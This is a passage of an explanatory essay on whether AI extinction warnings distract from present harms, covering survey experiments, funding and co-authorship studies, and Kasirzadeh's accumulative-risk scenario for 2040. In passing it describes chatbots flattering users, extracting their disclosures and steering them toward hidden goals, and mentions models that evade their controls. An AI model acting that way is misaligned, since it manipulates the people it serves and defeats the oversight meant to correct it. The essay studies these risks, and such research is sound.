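Insurance cannot cover extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or to claim. The grid can show that two people disagree about likelihood, but it cannot settle the hardest question, which is how many cases of discrimination should weigh as much as a small chance of extinction. Someone using it can still accept that extinction is possible and argue for tolerating the risk while more urgent work gets done.

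Two researchers who had helped with the Statement gave a different reason to address both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that the two kinds of harm share root causes. One is that developers cannot make AI systems reliably do what they intend. For example, an American health system wanted to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but used an algorithm that measured need by past spending. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would be a far more dangerous case of the same failure. The other cause is that competition pushes organisations to release systems early, while nobody holds them to account.

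Brauner and Chan also use the Dutch benefits affair as an example, but it supports only half of their argument. Officials intended the citizenship indicator to raise the scores of people who were not Dutch, and it did. Better technical control of the model would not have helped the affected parents, but outside scrutiny or a right to an explanation might have.

Their four proposals are public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI companies, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects. Several of these would help with both kinds of harm. An auditor who can inspect a company's development process might find a biased dataset or signs that a model evades its controls. Bender, Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors wanted companies to disclose their training data, which would help auditors find bias and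 possibly evasion too.

Some critics do not want an alliance, whatever the two sides have in common. Sætra and Danaher quote Bender, who said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with real harms, because they arrived late, hold power and ignore years of earlier work. Critics who regard talk of extinction as a political manoeuvre will see little point in filling in a grid with the people behind it.

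Safety researchers have their own complaint about AI ethics. They doubt whether its recommendations can be put into practice, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the scoping argument. Häggström, though, hardly ever hears them object to the work of AI ethicists. He had expected each side to accuse the other equally often of taking all the attention, but found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He is on the safety side himself and may notice its faults less, and it is also easier for safety researchers to be generous when their subject is getting prominent news coverage.

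Häggström sees AI ethics and AI safety researchers as natural allies against the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will delay the benefits of AI. Torres rejects this alliance and expects safety researchers to join the race for superintelligence as soon as they think they can control it. Häggström concedes that company leaders signed the Statement and kept racing, which lends some support to Torres's view.

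Some cooperation followed in October 2023, when the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, published a joint letter calling for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

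## Experiments on whether extinction warnings distract the public

If warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, people who have just read such warnings should worry less about biased algorithms and misinformation than people who have not. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants.

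### How the experiments worked

Hoes and Gilardi ran the first experiment on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced each sample for gender and political ideology. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

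Three of the four groups of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential threats from AI, one only about present harms, and one only about benefits. The fourth, a control group, saw no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone.

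Participants then rated AI's existential risks, present harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used three kinds of rating:

- Capability: how likely is it that AI will cause this, or be capable of causing it?
- Likelihood: how likely is this to happen within the next ten years?
- Impact: how significant would it be if it happened?

People can give very different answers about whether AI is capable of causing a harm, how likely the harm is, and how large its impact would be. Someone might think that AI is capable of causing mass unemployment, doubt that it will within ten years, and still expect enormous effects if it did. The first experiment asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question probably mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and about all three in the third.

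They had also registered their hypotheses, 69 in all, before collecting the data, and the distraction hypothesis was among them each time. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to try many comparisons and then present the best result as the one they had been looking for.

### What the headlines changed

The extinction headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The test needed this effect because headlines that didn't influence readers were unlikely to distract them from other harms.

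The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. By convention, a result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Researchers adjust p-values upwards when they make many comparisons, because some of those would otherwise look significant by luck.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
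|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability, present harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
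| Likelihood, present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms too, whereas distraction would have lowered those ratings. The effects in the third experiment were weaker but in the same direction.

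Only one result supports the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold, which is not enough on its own to dismiss the result. It is more doubtful because the third experiment was larger and did not reproduce it. The estimate in that experiment was slightly positive, and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42.

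However, half the participants in the second experiment were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome, whereas those in the third rated all the statements. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether the British participants account for the difference in results. Even in the second experiment, the rated likelihood of present harms rose, although not significantly. These participants may have come to see present harms as both less grave and more likely, and it is unclear whether that means they were less concerned.

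Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, because the effects on people's views of present harms changed direction from one measure to another and the one worrying result did not recur. Their title makes the stronger claim that such warnings "do not distract". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

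They also report that people are much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones. In the third experiment, participants rated present harms higher on capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. But people can think extinction is less likely than misinformation and still worry about it more. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took the existential outcomes literally. Perhaps they gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad. A ten-point scale also can't show that one outcome is thousands of times worse than another.

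### What five headlines cannot show

The participants answered questions in a single session, so the experiments can't show whether the effects last or what happens to people who read about extinction every week for years.

Longer exposure can change opinions about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at Harvard in March 2026, before and after a talk and discussion about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. Attendees had chosen to come, so their answers are weak evidence about the general public.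 The survey also measured only views on existential risk, not whether newcomers became less worried about discrimination.

The rating scales also let participants express high concern about both present harms and extinction, for example by giving each a nine. A minister with one free slot in the legislative timetable has to choose between them, and the critics' main complaint in 2023 was about choices of this kind.

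Extinction warnings can displace news coverage of present harms even if each reader's concern about those harms stays the same. Suppose an editor has room for one story about AI and runs a warning about extinction instead of a report on a biased welfare system. The warning makes no reader less concerned about bias, but thousands of people never learn about the welfare system. The comparison with a control group that saw no headlines tests whether one worry pushes out another in a reader's mind, so it does not capture this loss.

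The participants were legislators, editors, funders or researchers only by chance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, makes a similar point. It treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention open questions. It contrasts the result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

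### Which warnings move people to act

People who are concerned about AI do not necessarily sign petitions or write to politicians. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make people most likely to do so. The four work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they wanted a message that would help their campaign for stricter regulation.

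On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least, so each person saw a typical message three or four times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, which the ratings in the Zurich experiments did not.

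Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Participants more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score overall. Trippenbach and colleagues write that it came last in every demographic group, but their own breakdown shows it last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

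They attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death, poor intuition for exponential growth, and difficulty relating to dangers they have never experienced. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these explanations in the case of AI. The scores are also relative, so a theme can rank last and still move some people. And people who say a message would make them act may not do so.

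If these results are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to draw public energy away from campaigns against present harms, because it does little to mobilize people. Google searches suggest the same. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its Statement in May 2023, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

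The tests are less encouraging for AI ethics than the main result suggests. Discrimination was not one of the six themes, and inequality, the closest theme to it, also did poorly. Present harms compete for attention separately, so a campaign about children and chatbots might draw more attention away from biased welfare software than any warning about extinction does.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigners, without forgetting extinction, mobilise people over jobs and children to win laws on independent audits, safety testing before release, and company liability. These laws could later help prevent catastrophes as well. The researchers admit that such campaigns could achieve only age limits for chatbots. Critics usually accuse people worried about extinction of distracting the public from present harms. Under this proposal, those people would deliberately direct attention to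 present harms, though critics who distrust their motives may dislike that just as much.

### Laws, searches and grants after the 2023 letters

US policymaking in the months after the open letters offers some evidence on whether they drew institutions' attention away from present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislative attention. At the end of that month, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and she called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes, although introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

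The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Of its four roundtables on risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they did not want to minimise present harms, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them best. An international meeting may well be the right place to discuss global dangers, but ministers had limited time there and spent less of it on present harms.

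Public interest in AI ethics does not seem to have fallen because of the extinction coverage in spring 2023. Google searches for the field's best-known advocates and organisations were mostly as frequent during and after the coverage as before it, and some rose. Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before. Allowing for the general growth of interest in AI, most of the links between searches for existential risk and present harms are too weak to distinguish from zero. Copyright is an exception, as searches for it fell somewhat when interest in existential risk rose. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose with that interest. These patterns do not establish cause and effect, because a single news event can drive several kinds of search at once.

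The Ford Foundation, one large funder, increased its grants. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its grants to Gebru's DAIR Institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the letters appeared.

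People sometimes point to environmentalism, where warnings of climate catastrophe have not visibly ruined work on local pollution. Rich countries mostly began to worry about climate change after they had partly controlled air pollution. But air pollution still contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and nobody knows how much lower that figure would be if climate change had received less attention. Most people who work on current environmental damage also accept the more speculative climate risks, whereas many AI ethicists reject existential risk from AI.

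At least one prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has changed his mind about distraction. Narayanan, who writes about exaggerated claims for AI, said when the Zurich study appeared that he had known for more than a year that he had been wrong. He thinks the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's influence on policy since Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

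### How separate the two research communities are

Research on one subject could also draw people and money away from research on the other. Several researchers have mapped how far AI safety and AI ethics overlap, which gives some idea of how directly the two fields compete.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified papers and authors by keywords and looked at who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. Chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics researcher pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

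Their other main claim is that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and that share drops to zero once the 100 best-connected authors are removed from the network. But in control tests with randomly shuffled labels, the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the paths, and the share also drops to zero after the same removal. Most of this dependence therefore comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general.

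Researchers are also less clearly divided than the 83% figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had publication records that matched keywords from both fields.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, examines what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers and used a language model to score how seriously each one engaged with the other field, checking some of the scores themselves. About 95% of the papers hardly engaged with the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics.

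Only 32 papers openly rejected the other field's approach. These made up 1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers, which fits Häggström's impression that the hostility comes mostly from AI ethics. A reader of newspapers and social media in 2023 would have greatly overestimated how much academic work consists of this quarrel.

The same two researchers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, had earlier questioned whether AI safety is mainly about extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to keep a system accurate when its data contain errors. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk fell into the smallest of eight categories. Money for "AI safety" may therefore pay for work on present systems, and anyone who counts it all as money for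 preventing extinction will overestimate how much that cause competes with present harms for funding.

Their method probably exaggerates this. They searched for words such as "robust", which engineers use constantly, and left out online forums and most unpublished papers, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, too early to detect whether that year's open letters affected research.

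These studies make it less plausible that many people who would otherwise study discrimination have gone into AI safety. Most ethics researchers seem to continue their work without mentioning AI safety. But two groups that never write together can still compete for the same university posts and grants, which co-authorship data can't show.

### What would settle the question

We don't know how much money and legislative time present harms would have received without the extinction warnings, so growth alone does not show whether the warnings diverted any. Suppose two parliaments each spend 40 hours a year on present harms from AI. One then holds a series of hearings on extinction, and the next year it spends 45 hours on present harms. The other holds no such hearings and spends 60. Present harms received more time in both parliaments, but the first might have spent another 15 hours on them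 without the extinction hearings. Present harms may have lost funding in the same way, despite the larger grants from the Ford Foundation.

Committee transcripts are public in many countries, so researchers could measure directly how much time legislators spend on each subject. They would have to classify several years of hearings, questions and amendments, starting before ChatGPT's release. They would then have to compare legislatures where extinction warnings became prominent with similar ones where they did not. Comparing 2022 with 2024 would not isolate the effect of the warnings, because interest in every aspect of AI rose between those years. The order in which the duties in the EU's AI Act took effect might offer another test, if researchers can separate lobbying over extinction from other causes of delay.

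Lists of grants are not enough to show whether extinction warnings divert funding, because they include what a funder paid for but not what it turned down. Researchers would also need the rejected applications and some record of where the money would have gone otherwise. Regulators' staffing plans would be even more informative. An agency that moves ten inspectors from welfare algorithms to tests of the most advanced models has reduced its capacity to address present harms, whatever the public thinks about either subject.

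An experiment could also include legislators and their staff. Researchers could send randomly chosen legislative offices a briefing on extinction, a briefing on discrimination, both, or neither, and ask the staff to divide 100 hours of committee time among AI issues. Because the total is fixed, giving more time to one issue would leave less for the others, a choice the Zurich participants never had to make. Six months later, the researchers could check the official record to see which questions the legislators had asked.

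## How everyday harms could add up to collapse: Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms from AI could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. In her scenario, privacy breaches, disinformation and lost jobs gradually weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers. People who debate whether extinction risk distracts from present harms usually treat the two as separate subjects that compete for attention. If Kasirzadeh is right, a regulator who prevents such harms may also be reducing existential risk.

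### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writers on existential risk from AI have imagined a single catastrophic event. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord's claim that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

Kasirzadeh calls this view the decisive hypothesis and her own the accumulative hypothesis. She compares the slow build-up of harm to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission does almost nothing by itself, and to the growth of nuclear arsenals, where each new weapon slightly raises the danger of war.

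| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligence with harmful goals, as in the paperclip example | Many AI systems, each causing local trouble |
| Spread | Reaches almost every part of the economy and the state | Runs through particular sectors and then between them |
| Course | Fast, with nothing to slow it down | Slow, with partial recoveries, until a trigger causes collapse |

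The two hypotheses differ in what causes the final collapse, which can be sudden under either. Other writers use "decisive" to refer only to speed. Grey and Segerie, for example, apply it to systemic failures that happen quickly without any AI takeover. They also discuss the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading sent US share prices plunging within minutes, as a failure that people were able to repair.

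Accumulative risk doesn't require superintelligence. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in her commentary *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that if a technical limit stopped AI from improving, the danger of a takeover by a far more capable machine would disappear. The accumulative risk would remain, because organisations would still be putting existing AI into banks, armies and governments.

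### From a small fault to a sudden change

Kasirzadeh borrows her account of how harms accumulate from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. She describes four stages, which a power cut illustrates well:

1. Disturbance: something small goes wrong. One power line fails.
2. Spread through a network: the fault affects whatever depends on the failed part. Neighbouring lines have to carry the extra load.
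3. Amplification: the effects feed on themselves. The neighbouring lines overload and fail too, which puts still more load on the rest.
4. Sudden change past a threshold: the whole system moves into a different state. The region goes dark.

AI systems could fail in a similar way. A bug in one model might corrupt data that developers use to train others, which might then pass on larger errors. Feedback can also involve people. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

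### The world of 2040

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the harms it combines. The figures in it are part of the story, not forecasts.

- Manipulation: AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it to that person's reactions. Deepfakes are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible.
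- Insecurity: criminals break into internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators to steal identities, and use hijacked devices to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a document, or even a message from a friend, is authentic.
- Surveillance and erosion of trust: democracies monitor their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people change their behaviour because they assume someone is watching.
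- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
- Rights infringement: privacy breaches are routine, people censor themselves, and AI systems single out some groups for unwarranted scrutiny.

Some of what Kasirzadeh describes had begun long before she wrote. In *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks*, Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey (2022) cite a 2019 estimate that at least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance, including about half of advanced democracies. In their own survey of over 6,000 people in five Western countries, about 60% expected mass surveillance, fake online content, cyberattacks and privacy breaches to affect large numbers of citizens within ten years.

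The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, leaving billions of people without electricity. Financial markets already made unstable by AI-driven manipulation crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public deeply divided, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems that run hospitals and communications start making more serious errors because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and the damage may become irreversible.

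The trigger is a weak point in the scenario. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society that has become fragile enough, but a simultaneous attack on three continents is not modest and would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A smaller trigger would have illustrated the hypothesis better. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) examines blackouts that need no attacker, in which many AI agents manage electricity use and react to price changes in the same way at the same time. If the price dropped at two in the morning, for instance, a million electric cars might start charging in the same second.

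### What privacy loss and discrimination contribute

Kasirzadeh lists rights infringement, the R in MISTER, among the converging causes of the collapse, but gives it no step of its own and doesn't explain what it adds. Readers have to infer its role from the rest of the scenario.

Privacy loss seems to add a good deal to the damage in the scenario and to make that damage harder to repair. The weak security that lets home devices expose personal data also lets attackers use those devices against power grids. Personal data help propagandists tailor their messages. People who feel watched are also less likely to report problems or criticise officials in public, so governments will probably discover their mistakes later.

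Discriminatory profiling contributes much less to the collapse. Kasirzadeh writes that it treats people unjustly and widens inequality. Those people would presumably be less willing to trust officials in an emergency, but the attack, the crash and the wars would happen in much the same way without the profiling.

Discrimination could do more harm if it spread between institutions. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), bias in one widely used model could affect hiring, lending and content moderation at once. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* considers welfare agencies whose AI agents gradually develop an implicit social score from each other's judgements. Every agency might then refuse someone with a low score, even though no official had decided on such a policy.

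Even this would not necessarily destabilise a country. Some severely discriminatory states, such as apartheid South Africa, lasted for decades. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. A person who opposed discrimination only because it might lead to collapse would have little reason to help a small minority whose mistreatment threatened nobody else. Meredith Whittaker objects to this attitude. The accumulative hypothesis can give people another reason to prevent discrimination, but the injustice has to remain a reason by itself.

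### A model of damage and repair

Societies also repair damage, and a small invented model, which is not Kasirzadeh's, shows how much depends on this. Suppose AI causes d units of damage every year, and that institutions repair a share q of all existing damage each year. If the total is D, repair removes qD. The total stops changing when repair equals new damage:

qD = d, so D = d/q.

Suppose d is 2 and society collapses if the total reaches 25. A war or financial crisis then adds 8 units at once.

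| Yearly repair share | Damage levels off at | Damage after the shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 18 | Society survives |
| 0.1 | 20 | 28 | Society collapses |

The same shock has opposite results because the society with weaker repair carries more unrepaired damage. But if the repair share stays constant, 2 units of damage a year never cause a collapse by themselves, however long they continue. With a repair share of 0.2, yearly damage would have to rise to 5 units for the total to reach 25 without a shock.

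For everyday harms to build up towards collapse, yearly damage must therefore keep growing or repair must weaken. Kasirzadeh assumes that repair weakens because society becomes less able to correct itself as the effects of AI accumulate. The model can include this by making the repair share, q, fall as total damage, D, rises, for example q = 0.3 − 0.01D. The share is then 0.2 when damage is 10 and 0.1 when it is 20, so repair equals new damage at both levels. If damage is below 20, it returns to 10, but once it passes 20 it grows every year, even without another shock.

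A shock of 8 raises damage from 10 to 18. This society still recovers, but damage falls by only 0.16 in the first year, compared with 1.6 if the repair share had stayed at 0.2. A shock of 11 raises damage to 21, after which it grows slowly at first and reaches 25 about 14 years later. Damage can also reach 25 without a shock. If everyday harms add 2.3 a year instead of 2, repair can never keep up, and the total rises from 10 to 25 in a little over a century.

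### Whether repair weakens as harm grows

The accumulative hypothesis is much more plausible if harm makes societies less able to repair damage. Some historical evidence suggests that it does, though most of that evidence has nothing to do with AI.

Vredenburgh uses the financial crisis as her model case. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual problems did not lead to stricter rules. The system seemed sound until reserves were so low that a shock brought it down. The crisis prompted regulators to introduce stress tests, which check whether banks could survive a sudden loss.

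Archaeologists have found evidence in both directions. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, examined eight centuries of yearly records of building activity and climate in what is now the southwestern United States. The records cover five upheavals in which people adopted new beliefs, customs and architecture, and four of the five followed a period of declining resilience. But Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, found that populations became more resilient after surviving downturns. In the model, frequent harm can raise q because people get practice at recovering.

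In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes risks worse, and no public resistance that might reduce them. The Dutch benefits affair, in which institutions acted about eight years late, is an example of slow repair, but one case cannot show whether repair is getting slower.

Researchers would have to measure damage and repair separately, as biologists have done for ageing. *Measurements of damage and repair of binary health attributes in aging mice* reports that as mice and humans age, they develop new health problems faster and recover from existing ones more slowly. Researchers studying AI could similarly record how long authorities take to discover a discriminatory algorithm, withdraw it and compensate its victims, and whether these steps take longer as AI spreads. A society differs from an ageing body, though, because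 it can replace a failing institution with a new one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build societal resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. It defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.

### Formal models of single causes

Kasirzadeh left computer simulation of her hypothesis to future work. Some recent mathematical models cover parts of it, including ways AI might weaken people's ability to correct mistakes.

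*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) concerns people who let AI do work from which they would otherwise have learned. Let z be a person's capacity to adapt to new kinds of task and s the amount of exploring they still do themselves, both between 0 and 1. Capacity grows through exploration, at a rate set by η, and decays without it, at a rate set by ρ. It can stay steady above zero only if:

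z^(γ−1) × (1 − z) = ρ(1 − s) / (ηs)

The exponent γ measures how much existing capacity helps a person learn more. If γ is above 1, the left side has a maximum, while the right side keeps growing as people explore less. With the made-up values γ = 2 and η = 4ρ, a person who starts with high capacity settles at about 0.79 if s is 0.6, and at 0.5 if s is 0.5. If s falls any lower, capacity drops to zero. Meanwhile, that person may be finishing tasks faster than ever, so good current performance doesn't prove they can cope with change. The effect reverses if AI encourages people to explore more.

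*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which people who depend heavily on AI think less for themselves and produce poorer data, which developers then use to train new models. The models increasingly resemble their users but describe the world less accurately.

Both models provide a reason why repair might weaken, since people who cannot adapt or recognise mistakes will correct fewer errors. But each model covers only one cause, and the collapse it predicts follows from equations the modellers chose. To test Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, researchers would have to model several causes together and compare the results with real data.

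### What social media suggests about slow harm

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, published in October, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), computer scientists at Arizona State University, look for a precedent in social media. They warn of "trajectory neglect", in which safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single answers and identifiable incidents, and so underestimate harms that develop over a long period of use.

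Slow harms have no memorable moment for journalists to report, and their causes are hard to find. If someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be isolating them, or they may be using it because they were already lonely. Averages can also hide harm to some people. A study of adolescents found that social media use was associated with better well-being for some, worse well-being for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

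Checking individual posts would miss much of what happens on social media. Every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows someone only one side of an argument. Feedback also changes behaviour. Users who received approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later.

Li and colleagues suspect that chatbots could strengthen such loops, though they do not claim that chatbots have been shown to do more harm than feeds. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to one person's latest objection. The chatbot may also remember earlier conversations, and the same person may use it for work, shopping and emotional support.

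Their case study combines sycophancy (undue agreement with the user), manipulation and privacy loss. Someone might keep asking a chatbot about quarrels with friends. If the chatbot agrees each time, the person may return and reveal more. No single disclosure seems important, but together they expose the person's relationships and insecurities. If the company keeps or reuses this information in ways the person did not understand or authorise, the person has lost privacy. The chatbot could then exploit those insecurities to steer the person towards a hidden goal. Someone checking the answers one by one might approve them all.

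Researchers have tested some links in this chain. In one three-week study, sycophantic AI affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. In another study, GPT-4 was highly persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponents. But a four-week experiment that assigned people to different types of chatbot use found no significant effects from those assignments. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, though the chatbot may not have been the cause. Li and colleagues concede that nobody has demonstrated the full loop from sycophancy to privacy loss and manipulation.

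They use "accumulative" for harms they want people to take as seriously as existential threats, while Kasirzadeh uses it for a kind of existential risk. Their evidence therefore supports the beginning of her scenario, where AI changes what people believe and whom they trust, but not the collapse. Social media has had about two decades to cause this sort of damage, and countries that use it heavily still hold elections and repair their power grids. These countries may be good at repairing the damage, or they may have become more fragile without anyone noticing.

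### Past collapses and human survival

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that earlier civilisations were much less connected. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide, and a modern collapse could likewise become global.

Her reply explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic is an awkward example, because international connections also helped people recover. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence, and companies developed vaccines within a year. A worldwide collapse would be harder to repair than a local one, since no unaffected region could send help, but survivors would still have libraries, tools and the skills of billions of people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats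 the step from a catastrophe to an existential outcome as a separate problem, and Kasirzadeh's scenario largely skips that step.

Elements already in Kasirzadeh's scenario could complete the path to existential catastrophe. The wars might involve engineered pathogens that kill almost everyone, or a surveillance state might emerge from the chaos and become impossible to remove. With pathogens, the final catastrophe would be abrupt, and accumulated harm would matter mainly because it had made the war more likely. Kasirzadeh's arguments give much better support to a weaker version of her hypothesis, which she also mentions, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential.

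### Whether the hypothesis is too complex to use

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex, and that it is a reason to monitor thresholds and early warning signs.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis may be realistic and still be useless in practice, because she does not say at what level any harm becomes critical and leaves that question to others. Without thresholds, almost any course of events fits her account. Even if society doesn't collapse, the explanation can be that the harms have not yet accumulated enough.

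Ecologists have a general method for detecting some thresholds in advance. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* explains that as a system approaches a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, its fluctuations grow larger, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. The method is less reliable where people are involved. According to *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, adding human behaviour to an environmental model can hide these signals, although social data sometimes predict a change better than environmental data do.

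Kasirzadeh's reply is stronger if the aim is to find weaknesses rather than predict when a collapse will come. A bank supervisor can see that a bank has too little cash without knowing when the next crisis will come. A stress test for AI could check which hospitals, banks and benefits offices could keep working if a widely used model failed for three days.

### Distributed monitoring and central oversight

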